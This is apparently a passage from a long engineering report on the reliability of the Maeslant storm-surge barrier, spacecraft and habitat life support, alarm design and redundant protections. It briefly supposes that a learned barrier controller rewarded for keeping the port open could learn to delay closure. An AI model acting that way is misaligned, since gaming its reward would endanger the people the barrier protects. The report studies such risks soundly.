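Waasdorp (2025), in *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact on the Maeslant barrier's Non-Closure Probability*, describes how the barrier closes without human action. Its decision and support system, a program called BOS, combines weather forecasts, water levels and the state of the equipment. BOS starts closing the barrier when the forecast water level reaches the closing level, which is 3 metres above the Dutch reference level at Rotterdam and 2.9 metres at Dordrecht.

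BOS also times the closure according to the flow of the Rhine. When the flow is normal, the gates close as the sea rises past 2 metres. When it exceeds 6,000 cubic metres a second, they close at slack water, around low tide, which leaves more room behind them for the river water that can no longer reach the sea.

BOS sends its orders to a second program, BesW, which runs the docks, valves and pumps. For each gate, BesW floods the dock and opens its door. A machine called the locomobile, which has its own control program, then pushes the floating gate into the river. Finally, BesW lets water into compartments inside the gate until the gate sinks onto a sill on the riverbed. Moving the gates into position takes two and a half hours on average. After the storm, pumps empty the compartments and the gates float back to their docks.

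### Too few storms to count

Storms rarely call on the barrier. Mooyaart (2025), in *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance*, uses a simple formula for high water at the barrier. The number of times a year that the sea rises above $h$ metres is

$$F(h) = 10^{-(h-2.1)/0.75}$$

For the closing level of 3 metres this gives 0.063 a year, or about once in 16 years. The barrier has been in service since 1997, so by this formula the water should have reached that level about twice. Experts whom Waasdorp interviewed say the barrier has never faced a storm as severe as the one it was designed to withstand. Mooyaart knows of no reported failure of any storm surge barrier, but only a few dozen exist worldwide and most close rarely.

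A clean record of this length is weak evidence. A barrier that failed on one demand in ten would still work on both of two demands 81% of the time. By the rule of three, showing a failure probability below 1 in 100 would take about 300 closures without a failure, or nearly 5,000 years. Test closures can reveal worn parts and faulty procedures, but they do not reproduce the wind and waves of a severe surge. The failure probability therefore has to be estimated through analysis.

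### From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10

The design requirement allowed at most one failure in 1,000 demands, so the contractor made the closure fully automatic to avoid human error. But soon after the barrier was finished, experts at Rijkswaterstaat, the government body responsible for it, argued that it did not meet the requirement. Rijkswaterstaat decided in 2000 to redo the analysis. In 2003 the consultancy NRG put the failure probability at about 1 in 10, a hundred times the permitted value.

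Mooyaart gives two main reasons for the gap. First, the designers had estimated a single failure probability for all the software, whereas NRG estimated one for each of its tasks, and these probabilities add up. If a closure needed twenty tasks and each failed once in 2,000 closures (invented figures), the software would fail about once in 100. Second, even NRG's lowest probability for a single task was higher than the designers' figure for all the software.

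The designers had also assumed that a high-standard safety organisation would look after the barrier, but Rijkswaterstaat had not set one up. Full automation meant that no operator took part in closing the barrier, but people still had to maintain the equipment, and many of the estimated failure probabilities depended on how well they did so.

The estimate could have risen a hundredfold without any change to the barrier, because the two analyses made different assumptions. No count of storm failures was available to show which analysis was more accurate.

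### A weaker requirement, and people back in the loop

Rijkswaterstaat concluded that it could reduce the failure probability but could not reach 1 in 1,000. It therefore examined how a weaker requirement would affect the dikes behind the barrier. A 2006 study found that a limit of 1 in 100 would require raising only 6 to 12 kilometres of dikes, and Rijkswaterstaat adopted that limit. This was a reasonable trade, since the dikes and the barrier protect the same land. But a reader who sees only that the barrier "meets its requirement" would not know that the permitted failure probability had increased tenfold.

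Even 1 in 100 required improvements. Rijkswaterstaat began basing maintenance on the risk that each component poses, and it made repair by staff during a closure a formal part of the system. If a pump or a program fails, a trained crew is supposed to get the closure going again, which lowers the assessed probability of failure. The barrier now relied on people as a backup, although its designers had excluded them as a source of error.

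The analysts account for repairs after they have calculated the fault tree. They lower the probability of each combination of failures that would prevent the barrier from closing if the staff have a suitable repair for it. Waasdorp reports that the fault tree alone gives a failure probability of about 0.07. To reduce this to 0.01, the staff's repairs have to work in about six out of every seven closures that would otherwise fail.

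That is a demanding requirement for $P(B \mid A, H)$, the backup's failure probability in the basic relation. The crew would be working in a severe storm, with the surge limiting their time, and Waasdorp found that tests or standardised training assessments do not always support the success rates in the model. A comparison of training levels put the barrier's failure probability at 0.004 with a highly trained crew, 0.01 with normal training and 0.09 with poor training. The figure of 0.01 is an assumption, because the calculation scales all the results to give that value for normal training. The error rates come from a 1983 nuclear industry handbook that is also the basis of Rijkswaterstaat's model, so the comparison does not check that model independently. It does show that poor training could remove almost all the benefit of having a crew.

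Mooyaart reports that the barrier has often fallen short of even the weaker requirement of 1 in 100 in regular assessments. Rijkswaterstaat has since added a second way to control the ballast system, which fills and empties the gates. In 2022, its reliability experts still said that the assessment missed important ways the barrier could fail and was too poor to validate.

Part of the problem is the size of the analysis, which has more than 1,200 pages of fault trees and over 7,000 lines in a database. The written report does not always match the model. Waasdorp found components with a failure probability of exactly 0 and others with exactly 1, and the documentation was not clear enough to show whether the analysts had intended this. A model that nobody can check or update may be less useful than a smaller, less detailed one.

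### Why failure to close dominates the flood risk

The barrier can let Rotterdam flood in other ways. The forecast may be too low, so BOS never starts a closure. River water may build up behind the closed gates, or the sea may break them. To compare these causes, Mooyaart simulated 100 million combinations of surge, tide, river flow and barrier behaviour and counted how often the water at Rotterdam rose above 3.6 metres, the level at which the city's dikes are expected to fail.

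Without the barrier, this would happen about once in 100 years. The table shows the number of floods in a million years with the barrier. The second column is for a barrier that fails to close on 1 demand in 100, and the third is for one that fails on 1 in 1,000.

| Cause | Failure to close: 1 in 100 | Failure to close: 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier fails to close | 100 | 10 |
| Forecast too low, so no closure ordered | 10 | 10 |
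| Water too high despite closed gates | 20 | 20 |
| Gates break | 2 | 2 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | 140 | 42 |

With the current requirement of at most one failure in 100 demands, failure to close accounts for more than 70% of the floods. The simulation assumes that failure rate, so the percentage is not evidence for it. If the barrier failed once in ten demands, as NRG estimated in 2003, failure to close would cause about 1,000 floods in a million years, or about 97% of the total. If it failed once in 1,000 demands, the share would be about 24%, and river water would become the main problem.

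For any failure probability near the official one, the priority is therefore to make the closure more reliable, which reduces the risk more than stronger gates or better forecasts would. However, a tenfold improvement in reliability reduces the number of floods only about threefold.

The sea is also rising, and Mooyaart calculates that a rise of about a quarter of a metre would double or triple the risk. The requirement that best balances the cost of improvements against the cost of floods could then become ten times stricter.

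### Shared causes and omitted events

Mooyaart also developed a method for choosing improvements, which narrows a checklist of 85 possible improvements through a desk study and two expert sessions. When applied to an older version of the barrier's analysis, it selected formal repair by staff, which Rijkswaterstaat had already introduced, and the study of common-cause failures, which was new. The ballast system is the obvious place to begin that study because it contains many identical components, and the recommended first step is to analyse their existing test data. Present analyses of the Dutch barriers borrow data from the nuclear and offshore industries, but valves and pumps in a storm surge barrier may share failures more or less often than equipment in those industries.

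Another weakness is that the assessment assumes the probability of a failed closure is the same in every storm, because there are too few storm closures to estimate anything else. In effect, it uses an ordinary failure rate for $P(A \mid H)$. Waasdorp asked four experts which dangers the analysis omits or underrates, and by what percentage each would raise the failure probability. For storm conditions, their upper estimates, which nobody has data to confirm or refute, averaged an increase of 63%. The highest was 100%, which would raise the barrier's failure probability from 1% to 2%.

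The experts disagreed about much else. For example, most counted human decisions among the dangers, but one thought such decisions made a failed closure less likely. Across all the events they named, the average middle estimate was a 5% increase in the probability of failure per event, which would raise a probability of 1% to 1.05%.

Waasdorp combines these events into a total failure probability of 0.31 to 0.34 but warns against taking it literally. The total is too high because the formula counts the barrier's existing 1% failure probability again for every event. The published totals imply about 36 events, and the formula would give 0.30 for 36 events even if none of them added any risk. Adding up the 36 average increases instead gives a total increase of about 180%, which would raise the failure probability from 1% to nearly 3%. This figure is also rough, because some of the events overlap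 and only four people made the estimates.

The same thesis separately lists 58 candidate events, from missed maintenance and lost expertise to a pandemic that leaves too few staff. One person drew up the list, with informal help from experts, and many of the events turned out to be very unlikely or already covered. The list is best used as a set of questions for the people who maintain the analysis.

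### Verifying the design of BesW

Rijkswaterstaat intends to replace the barrier's control software and wants an exact description of what the new software must do. *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025) gives such a description for BesW and checks it mathematically.

They started with Rijkswaterstaat's detailed design document, which contains 15,000 lines of low-level code and tables of pump and valve settings. They translated it into about 5,000 lines of mCRL2, a language for describing systems whose parts act at the same time. The model has about 500 trillion possible states, including test modes and broken equipment.

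They then wrote down 40 properties that the model should have. One is that the "open door" step finishes if, and only if, at least two switches report that the dock door is open. A program called a model checker determines whether any sequence of events that the model allows can violate a property, whereas a test tries only selected sequences. Checking each property took less than forty minutes on a large server.

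Of the 40 properties, 36 held immediately. Three more held after the researchers corrected the wording. In one of these, experts on the barrier had deliberately left out a condition to test whether the method would detect the omission. The last property was wrong and could not be corrected. It required the dock pumps to stay off while the gate was out of position, a function that came from an earlier design document and no longer applied.

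The work also revealed a fault in the design document. When some pumps break down, the programmed rules can switch on more of the others than the electricity supply is designed to power. Beers and colleagues do not describe the consequences, but if the overload cut the power, the working pumps could stop too.

The researchers simplified the model to keep the calculation manageable. It uses only a few representative water levels and replaces a calculation based on many sensors with a single reading. It leaves out exact timing, messages to the operators, the protocol for communication with BOS, and some combinations of failed pumps and valves. The last omission matters for coupled risk because a shared cause, such as water in a cabinet, can produce combinations that seem too unlikely to check.

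### Why a proof does not give a failure probability

The verification shows that the model of BesW has the stated properties, but it does not cover the code that runs the barrier. An earlier project wrote a mathematical specification for BOS and produced the program from it by hand. Other researchers later compared the component that determines whether the water will be too high with its specification and found discrepancies. The replacement for BesW could contain similar errors unless somebody also checks the finished code.

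Correct code can also receive wrong information. The "open door" step relies on two switches. If ice or a wiring fault made both report an open door, BesW would follow its rule and start the next step with the door still shut. The Mars Polar Lander was probably lost in a similar way, when its software correctly followed a false signal. The proof establishes what BesW does with each set of readings, but not how often the readings are false, and the failure probability depends on both.

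A rough formula shows where the proof fits. If $S$ is a fault in the software and $R$ is everything else that can stop a closure, including false readings, broken hardware and loss of power, then

$$P(\text{failure to close}) = P(S) + P(R \mid \text{no } S) \times (1 - P(S))$$

before any repair by the crew. Verification is a reason to lower $P(S)$, but it doesn't determine by how much, and it leaves $P(R \mid \text{no } S)$ as it was.

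Lowering $P(S)$ could still make a noticeable difference. The software that operates the dock doors contributes most to the existing fault tree's total, and its failure probability was estimated with an outdated method. When Waasdorp moved this software up one reliability class, the total fell by a fifth. The verification of BesW, which controls the doors, gives Rijkswaterstaat some grounds for such a change, but the choice of class would still be a matter of judgement.

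### If the forecast or the decision were learned

BOS could keep its programmed rule and receive its water levels from a learned forecasting model. The barrier does not work this way, so the consequences described here are inferences from its published figures.

In Mooyaart's simulation, the probability that BOS orders no closure when the sea will reach $h$ metres is

$$P(\text{no closure ordered} \mid h) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{h - 3.1}{0.2}\right)$$

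where 0.2 metres is the typical forecast error. For a surge of 3.6 metres this is 0.6%, and over all surges above that level it averages about 0.1%.

Suppose a learned model had the same typical error but also put the peaks of large surges 30 centimetres too low. The probability of a missed closure would rise to 16% at 3.6 metres, and to about 4% over all the dangerous surges. That would mean about 400 floods in a million years from missed closures alone, four times as many as from failures to close. The forecast would then be the weakest part of the system, although it might be very accurate on ordinary days. It is unknown whether learned models have such a bias for surges. The studies of record-breaking weather gave mixed results for wind, which drives the surge.

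The repair crew might not help in this case. They can see a jammed door or a dead pump, but a forecast of 2.8 metres would give them no apparent reason to come in. Somebody would have to doubt the forecast early enough to leave two and a half hours to close the barrier.

Anyone can read the rule "close at a forecast of 3 metres" and argue about whether the level is right. If a learned system replaced that rule, it might have no such line to inspect. It would also have very few real surges to learn from, because the sea reaches the closing level about once in 16 years and the dangerous level about once in 100. Nearly all its training surges would therefore have to be simulated. If its makers rewarded it for keeping the port open, it could also learn to wait, like the underpass controller.

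The verification of BesW would also need review. Beers and colleagues assumed that BOS sends its commands in a sensible sequence, so that it never sends the command to move a gate out while the dock door is shut. The design document does not rule out such a command. A learned replacement for BOS would have to keep to the same sequence in every storm, or the 40 checked properties would no longer cover every command BesW might receive.

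## Life support: when the time margin is hours

In a spacecraft, an underwater habitat or a mine refuge, the people inside create part of the physical hazard themselves by using up oxygen and breathing out carbon dioxide, whereas the Maeslant barrier's repair crew works against a surge from outside. The time margin starts to shrink as soon as the life-support equipment stops, but the people may notice nothing for hours.

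### What life support has to do

Life support supplies oxygen, removes carbon dioxide, maintains pressure or ventilation, and keeps temperature and humidity within bounds.

A spacecraft has to do all of this inside a sealed shell, and weightlessness makes even simple jobs harder. For example, water that condenses on a cold surface does not drain away, so the space station needs machinery to suck it up and separate it from the air.

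An underwater habitat usually holds air at the pressure of the surrounding water. The effect of a gas on the body depends on its partial pressure, which is the part of the total pressure that the gas contributes. At 20 metres, where the pressure is about three times that at the surface, air with 1% carbon dioxide affects people roughly as 3% would at the surface. The occupants also can't evacuate quickly, because after a long stay they need many hours of gradual decompression to surface safely.

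In a mine, moving air brings oxygen and carries away methane, dust and fumes. If the main fan of a US underground coal mine stops and no backup takes over, federal rules require people to leave the working sections. If ventilation doesn't return within 15 minutes, everyone must leave the mine and the operator must cut the power to underground circuits, because a spark could ignite methane. An AI monitor on an ordinary underground circuit would lose power while people were still leaving.

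### How quickly each loss becomes dangerous

A large hole leaves the least time. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory of what permanent settlements in space would need, uses a standard formula for air escaping into a near vacuum at constant temperature:

$$p(t) = p_0\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

When a compartment has a hole, its pressure falls to about 37% of the starting value in a time $\tau$, which is proportional to the compartment's volume and inversely proportional to the hole's area. In a compartment of 1,000 cubic metres, $\tau$ is 20 hours for a hole of one square centimetre and 12 minutes for a hole of 100 square centimetres. With the larger hole, the pressure falls by a fifth in two to three minutes. A message between Earth and Mars takes about 3 to 22 minutes each way, so a crew on Mars could not wait for instructions.

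When removal stops, carbon dioxide builds up over hours. Suppose four people live in 100 cubic metres of initially clean air and each produces about 1 kilogram of the gas a day. A kilogram fills about 0.55 cubic metres at room temperature, so the concentration rises by about 2.2 percentage points a day, reaching 1% after about 11 hours and 3% after about 33 hours. The table compares these concentrations with limits from NASA, the US coal mine rules and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which recommends limits for US workplaces.

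| Limit for carbon dioxide | Concentration | Hours until the example reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| NIOSH, full work shift; US coal mines, working areas | 0.5% | 5.5 |
| NASA, stays of 7 to 180 days | 0.7% | 8 |
| NASA, 24 hours | 1.3% | 14 |
| NASA, 1 hour | 2% | 22 |
| US coal mine refuges, brief peaks | 2.5% | 27 |
| NIOSH, 15 minutes | 3% | 33 |
| NIOSH, immediately dangerous to life or health | 4% | 44 |

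The limits differ because they apply to different lengths of exposure. Passing 0.5% carbon dioxide is not yet an emergency, but at around 3% people breathe harder and may get headaches. This includes the person who has to repair the equipment, so a delay also makes the human backup less reliable. Real cabins rarely start with clean air. If the air already held 0.4% carbon dioxide when removal stopped, every time in the table would be more than four hours shorter.

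Oxygen lasts longer. A person uses about 0.84 kilograms a day, according to Turyshev's reference figures. If the oxygen supply stopped too, the concentration would fall below 19.5%, the minimum for US coal mines, after about 13 hours. After 33 hours it would be about 17.5%, which gives people roughly as much oxygen as at an altitude of 1,500 metres. Most healthy people tolerate that well, so carbon dioxide is the more urgent problem in this room, and a spare oxygen bottle would not extend the time margin.

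A single function can have several time margins. Turyshev describes a section of a space greenhouse whose plants give off 22.5 tonnes of water vapour a day. If the pump that returns the condensed water fails, a large enough tank can provide a margin of a whole day. If the condenser itself fails, the humidity climbs from 60% to 80% in about seven minutes. He chose 80% as a control limit, and plants would not die at once. A hazard table entry of "humidity control fails" would hide this difference.

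### The air in the cabin as a backup

Mattenberger and Mathias's *Cabin Environment Physics Risk Model* calculates how long a crew can survive after life support fails, whereas some risk assessments assume that the crew dies immediately. The model covers a generic NASA spacecraft that holds four people and 16 cubic metres of air and takes at most four hours to return to Earth. It tracks the gases in the cabin and the tanks until the crew has too little oxygen or too much carbon dioxide to survive.

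If the cabin loses 10 kilograms of air an hour from the start of the mission, valves release air from the tanks to replace it, and the crew has 5.88 hours. If the tanks are empty but the cabin is not leaking, the figures imply that the cabin's oxygen would last about 5.7 hours. If carbon dioxide removal fails, the control system adds nitrogen, and later oxygen, until a relief valve opens and vents some of the carbon dioxide overboard.

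Once Mattenberger and Mathias counted this buffer, life support fell from second to sixth among the subsystems that contribute most to the risk of losing the crew. With the buffer included, a fourth power supply reduced the risk more per kilogram than a second valve behind every valve that could leak. The old assumption had seemed cautious, but it made the extra valves look like the best use of added mass.

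Their survival thresholds are assumptions and are far above the exposure limits in the table. In the description of the model, the carbon dioxide threshold is about 10 kilopascals, or 10% of the air at sea-level pressure, but in the test where carbon dioxide removal fails, it is about 6. If the relief valve vented no gas, carbon dioxide would reach the lower threshold after about 6.5 hours and the higher one after about 11.

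The model also assumes perfect sensing, and its developers list the timing of failure detection among future improvements. In the leak scenario, the crew has 5.88 hours of air and needs four hours to return, which leaves less than two hours to discover the problem and decide to leave. If a monitor raised the alarm two hours late, the leak would be fatal, although it is classified as survivable in the model.

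### Repair against the clock

A crew that cannot go home has to repair the equipment in time. Turyshev expresses the requirement as an inequality:

time to detect + time to isolate + time to restore < time that the buffer lasts

In the room with four people, suppose an alarm sounds about an hour after carbon dioxide removal stops, which leaves 32 hours before the air reaches 3%. If repair times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 8 hours, the probability that a repair takes longer than $t$ hours is

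$$P(R > t) = e^{-t/8}$$

With 32 hours available, the probability of being too late is 0.018. If a faulty monitor shows normal air for the first 16 of those hours, only 16 remain and the probability rises to 0.135, more than seven times as high. "Too late" means that the air has passed 3%, not that anyone has died.

Whether 0.018 is acceptable depends on how often the equipment fails. Turyshev approximates the rate of harm by multiplying the rate of each type of failure by the probability that its repair outlasts the buffer, and then adding the results:

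$$\lambda_{\text{harm}} \approx \sum_a \lambda_a \, P(T_{\text{repair}} > T_{\text{buffer}} \mid a)$$

This is the report's basic relation with time included. In the example, a failure occurs once in ten years and the designer allows harm once in 10,000 years, so at most one repair in 1,000 may come too late. Both figures are design assumptions. Even with a prompt alarm, the room's risk is 18 times what that standard allows. The room would need a time margin of about 55 hours to meet it.

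The occupants could gain time with lithium hydroxide, a powder that absorbs carbon dioxide. Absorbing each kilogram of the gas takes at least 1.1 kilograms of the powder, so about 4.4 kilograms would last four people a day. That would raise the margin from 32 to 56 hours and reduce the probability of a late repair to 0.0009. The powder usually sits in a canister with a fan, which a power cut would stop along with the main equipment. In some mine refuges, it hangs in curtains instead, which need no power.

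Real repair times, however, may not follow the exponential distribution. In *Lower Level Repair Can Easily Fail Due to High Complexity*, the NASA engineer Harry Jones (2020) revisits data that Joseph Wohl analysed on several thousand repairs of electronic equipment in the 1960s. Repair times were nearly exponential in laboratory demonstrations, but repairs of the same equipment in the field often took much longer. In a representative set of field data, technicians finished 54% of repairs within an hour and 92% within ten hours. An exponential distribution that matched the first-hour figure would leave 0.04% of repairs unfinished after ten hours, but the actual share was 8%.

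The Weibull distribution can represent such a long tail:

$$P(R > t) = e^{-(t/a)^b}$$

With $b = 1$ it is the exponential distribution. The laboratory data had a $b$ of about 1 and the longer field repairs about 0.5. Setting $b$ to 0.5 and $a$ to 4 hours keeps the mean at 8 hours but changes the risk:

| Hours left | Repair too late, exponential | Repair too late, long tail |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
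| 32 | 0.018 | 0.059 |
| 56 | 0.0009 | 0.024 |

The two columns agree at 16 hours only because of the figures chosen. Beyond 16 hours, extra time helps much less when the tail is long. A prompt alarm then reduces the probability of a late repair by a factor of 2.3 instead of 7.4, and reducing that probability to one in 1,000 takes 191 hours, or nearly 29 kilograms of lithium hydroxide on top of the original margin. Wohl's equipment is old, and the quicker field repairs were close to exponential, so the last column shows the direction of the error better than its size. But the reason for the tail probably still holds. Most faults are easy to diagnose and a few are baffling, so the average repair time is a poor guide to the repairs that endanger a crew.

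### Missed alarms and false alarms

A missed alarm uses up the time margin, and alarms are sometimes missed because no sensor measures the relevant condition directly. *Challenges to Cabin Humidity Removal Presented by Intermittent Condensing Conditions* (von Jouanne and Williams, 2007) reviews six years of conventional air conditioning in the American part of the space station. The heat exchangers had no sensor to show whether water was condensing in them. Staff inferred this from a pressure sensor further along, which responded only above a certain amount of water, so an exchanger could get wet and dry out again without any signal.

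This wetting and drying did damage because the water left a deposit each time it dried. The unit in the airlock went through more than 60 cycles in its first 500 days. Within its first year, its water separator began to spill water into the air stream. Engineers on the ground later found that a fine filter had gradually clogged. As they kept testing, their clean water dissolved the deposits and cleared the blockage, which shows that testing can make a fault harder to diagnose.

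A learned monitor could estimate condensation from the same sensors, but nobody could check the estimate without a direct measurement. Tests at the most extreme humidity would not have been enough either, because the greatest difficulties came from low and intermittent humidity. The station's designers had concentrated on the most extreme conditions in ground testing.

There was also a false alarm on the space station on 14 January 2015. Flight controllers saw the pressure rise in a cooling-water loop and then in the cabin, which could have meant that ammonia, a toxic coolant from the station's outer loops, was leaking inside. All six crew members shut themselves into the Russian segment, and controllers switched off non-essential equipment in the American one. There was no leak. NASA traced the alarm to a temporary error in a data-relay computer, which was conventional automation rather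 than AI. Controllers cleared the error by switching the computer off and on again, and the crew returned later that day.

The crew was right to retreat, given the information it had. Suppose that ignoring a real leak would kill someone one time in ten, and that retreating would do so one time in 10,000 (invented figures). Retreating is then safer whenever the chance of a real leak exceeds about one in 1,000. But the safety of a retreat also depends on the equipment in the refuge. In June 2007, when the Russian segment's computers had failed, the same alarm would have sent the crew into that segment, where the oxygen generator had stopped.

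False alarms are also hard to avoid when a monitor checks frequently. If it checks the air once a minute and wrongly raises an alarm in one check out of 100,000, it produces about five false alarms a year. If a real loss of life support occurs once in ten years, there are about 50 false alarms for each real loss.

People who have sat through 50 false alarms may not hurry for the next. If a monitor misses a share $m$ of real losses and people dismiss a share $d$ of the true alarms, the probability that nobody responds in time is

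$$m + (1 - m)\,d$$

A sensitive monitor might miss only 1% of losses but raise so many false alarms that people dismiss one true alarm in five. They would then fail to respond to about 21% of real losses. A less sensitive monitor might miss 5%, but if people dismissed only 2% of its true alarms, they would fail to respond to only about 7% of real losses. These figures are invented too, but they show why an engineer cannot choose an alarm threshold from the monitor's error rates alone.

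### What learned monitors have shown so far

*Space AI* (2025), a broad review, considers decision support the most credible role for learned systems in life support. They would forecast demand, detect unusual trends and recommend actions, while a conservative control system kept the equipment within certified limits. The review suggests that a learned monitor could combine readings such as conductivity, cloudiness and pressure to find contaminated water earlier than simple thresholds would. This is plausible because several readings can drift together before any of them crosses its threshold. Only tests with known faults can show how much time the monitor would gain.

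Such tests are difficult because few life-support systems have a reliable record of past faults. *Unraveling Anomalies in Time* (2024) analyses telemetry from a bio-regenerative system, which uses plants and other organisms to provide food and recycle air, water and waste. The researchers had no labelled faults and no clear definition of an unhealthy state, so they used two algorithms to search for stretches of data unlike the rest. They then extracted four sets of features from those stretches and grouped similar stretches into types of anomaly. The team had earlier compared six unsupervised methods, three classical and three based on deep learning.

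This can help an operator sort unusual events, but it doesn't show how often an algorithm misses a fault, because that would require a list of the faults that occurred. The study was particularly concerned with food production, and according to Turyshev, a crop takes months to replace. A method that works on that timescale may be too slow for carbon dioxide.

Satellites have produced far more data. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares three supervised deep-learning methods and two unsupervised statistical ones on ESA-ADB, a large set of telemetry. It attributes the difficulty to noisy, irregular data in which faults are rare. Because faults are rare, a high overall accuracy means little, as with the pump controller on dry days. A buyer should ask for the missed-alarm rate for each type of fault, the number of false alarms a month, and the delay before a correct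 alarm. Good results on satellites would still not show how well a monitor performs on cabin air, which changes with the number of people present and how hard they work.

None of this work put a learned system in control of air that people were breathing. Turyshev cites experiments in which learned software steered a free-flying robot inside the space station, but the robot had no part in life support. He would allow AI a wider role in diagnosis and maintenance only if its commands had independent limits and the system could return to a safe state.

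Turyshev's numerical example shows when a learned diagnostic tool could help. A repair takes 18 hours: 8 for diagnosis, 4 for waiting, 4 to exchange the part and 2 for checks. If AI cut the diagnosis to 1 hour, the repair would take 11. In the room with four people, if 32 hours are left, both repairs finish in time. If 16 hours are left, the slower repair finishes two hours too late and the faster one five hours early. If the part takes 30 days to arrive, the totals are 738 and 731 hours, and the AI makes no practical difference. All these durations are his assumptions, not measurements of an AI tool.

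### Buffers, spares and common causes on long missions

A repair also has to leave enough time to restore the buffer before the next failure. Turyshev considers a settlement of 1,000 people whose water processor fails for ten days in every 35. The processor has to treat 35 days of waste water in the other 25 days, so it needs at least 1.4 times the capacity it would need if it never failed. With only 1.25 times, 15 tonnes of untreated water would accumulate each cycle, and any tank would eventually overflow. The schedule is hypothetical, but the same arithmetic applies to any buffer that is repeatedly drawn down.

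A second unit can keep the service going during a repair. If two independent units each fail at a rate $\lambda$ and take a time $\tau$ to repair, both are out of action at a rate of about

$$2\lambda^2\tau$$

because either unit can fail first and the other then has to fail during the repair. With one failure per unit in ten years, cutting the repair time from seven days to one reduces the rate of double failures from about once in 2,600 years to once in 18,000.

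Common-cause failures can remove most of this benefit. In Turyshev's example, two service robots each fail once in five years. Cutting their repair time from 48 hours to 6 makes double failures eight times rarer if the robots fail independently. If a shared fault, such as one in their software, also stops both once in 1,000 years, double failures become only 1.36 times rarer. The failure rates and repair times in these examples are again design assumptions, but the formula is sound for rare failures.

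Spare parts are the traditional answer to unreliable equipment, and they work for random failures, such as a worn bearing. Jones and Ewert, in *Ultra Reliable Closed Loop Life Support for Long Space Missions*, estimate that enough spares for very high reliability would weigh about as much as the original system, if the system is not too unreliable to begin with. Jones (2016), in *We Can't Count on Repairing All Failures Going to Mars*, doubts that new life-support equipment will mostly fail at random. He argues that errors in requirements, design or materials cause groups of related failures, and that, judging by the space station's history, fixing these would probably require design changes that a crew on the way to Mars could hardly make.

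Whether a spare helps depends on the type of common cause. Jones (2012) distinguishes a common event, such as a single external shock that disables every running unit, from a common mode, in which units fail in the same way for the same reason, perhaps months apart. A spare in a locker, or a stored copy of a learned monitor, can survive a common event but shares any design defect of the unit it replaces.

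*Diverse Redundant Systems for Reliable Space Life Support* (Jones, 2015) sets a target of less than one fatal life-support failure in 1,000 missions of several years. In theory, three independent units would meet this target if each failed on one mission in ten. But if 10% of each unit's failures came from causes that disable every unit (a beta of 0.1), two units would both fail on about 1.8% of missions, and all three on about 1.1%. Adding a fourth or fifth identical unit could not bring the figure below 1%, which is ten times the target. Jones similarly concludes that typical common causes make identical units beyond the second ineffective, and that a mission might need three, four or five units of different designs. The target and the one-in-ten failure rate are his design assumptions, so the number of units needed would change with them.

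Operating experience will take a very long time to confirm such figures. As an illustration, Turyshev sets a target of a 99% chance that a habitat survives a century without a catastrophic failure. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would require about 30,000 years of operation without a catastrophe, added up over habitats that are alike but fail independently.

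## Designing protections that do not fail together

Giving the backup its own raised power supply would prevent more floods in the underpass than halving the learned controller's failure probability. At present the road floods an average of 0.001 times a year (0.1 severe storms × 0.05 for the controller × 0.2 for the backup). Halving the controller's failure probability would reduce this to 0.0005. The separate power supply would cut the backup's failure probability from 0.2 to 0.02, which would reduce flooding to 0.0001 times a year.

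Even 0.0005 is optimistic, because it assumes that the backup float switch still fails one time in five when the controller fails. Most of the joint failures are caused by water in the shared cabinet, which a better model would not prevent. If retraining halved the controller's failures but prevented none of those caused by water, the float switch would fail in about 40% of the controller's remaining failures, and the road would flood almost as often as before.

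### The order of protections

Engineers generally prefer protections that depend on the fewest things working during the hazard. This gives roughly the following order, from most to least preferred.

| Protection | At the underpass | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard or the need for control | Close the dip and send traffic another way | Construction, longer journeys | The danger moves, for example to a level crossing |
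| Passive protection | Ridges and ditches that keep rain off the slopes, a larger sump | Land and building work | Leaves block the ditch, or a storm exceeds its capacity |
| Simple, separate backup | A third pump with its own float switch and generator | Equipment, fuel, regular tests | An overlooked shared need, or a fault nobody notices until the storm |
| Limits on the AI's commands | The controller cannot stop the pumps when the water is high | Less room to save electricity | The limit blocks the right action in a hazard nobody considered |
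| People | A technician with a hand switch | Wages and training, every year | The technician comes too late or never gets the call |

Closing the dip permanently would end the risk of drowning there, but the town presumably needs the road. The sump cannot drain by gravity because the canal lies above it. So the station has to keep its pumps, and the owner can only reduce how much they have to pump.

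Much of the water runs down the slopes from outside the dip. A ridge across the top of each slope, with a ditch behind it, would divert that water without a sensor or a motor. If storms then overloaded the station once in 50 years instead of once in ten, the flood risk would fall to a fifth, even if everything in the station still shared one cabinet. Doubling the area of the sump would double the time the water takes to rise, though it would not reduce the inflow.

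Limits on commands are most useful where the AI could create the hazard. At Cleveland Dam, a drain too narrow to lower the gate quickly might have given the people in the river time to leave, whatever the control system commanded. But it would also have slowed the gate in a flood, when the gate has to be open. The engineer therefore has to check a limit against every hazard, not only the one that prompted it.

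### A backup with its own power

Moving the cabinet to higher ground is cheaper than building a separate backup. It also reduced the risk more in the earlier comparison, to 0.00005 floods a year against 0.0001 for the separate backup. But that comparison left out power cuts, which the table includes at the earlier rate of one severe storm in twenty.

| Design | Floods a year, no power cuts | Floods a year, with power cuts |
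|---|---|---|
| Present station | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Same equipment, cabinet raised | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| Separate backup pump, raised, on mains power | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| Separate backup pump, raised, with its own generator | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

With power cuts included, only the last design helps much, and its backup has to have a separate source of power, not just a second cable from the same grid. The backup also needs its own pump, because the present float switch can only start pumps that will already have stopped when the cabinet got wet. The backup's outlet pipe should end above the highest level of the canal, or a full canal will make all three pumps ineffective at once.

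The station still has no safe state for a petrol spill during a storm. A barrier arm across each entry lane would provide one. An electromagnet would hold the arm up until high water, a petrol-vapour detector or a power failure released it, and the arm would then fall by its own weight. The exit lanes would stay open so that cars already in the dip could leave. But the arm would also fall at every brief dip in the power, and drivers who often find it down for no reason may start to drive round it.

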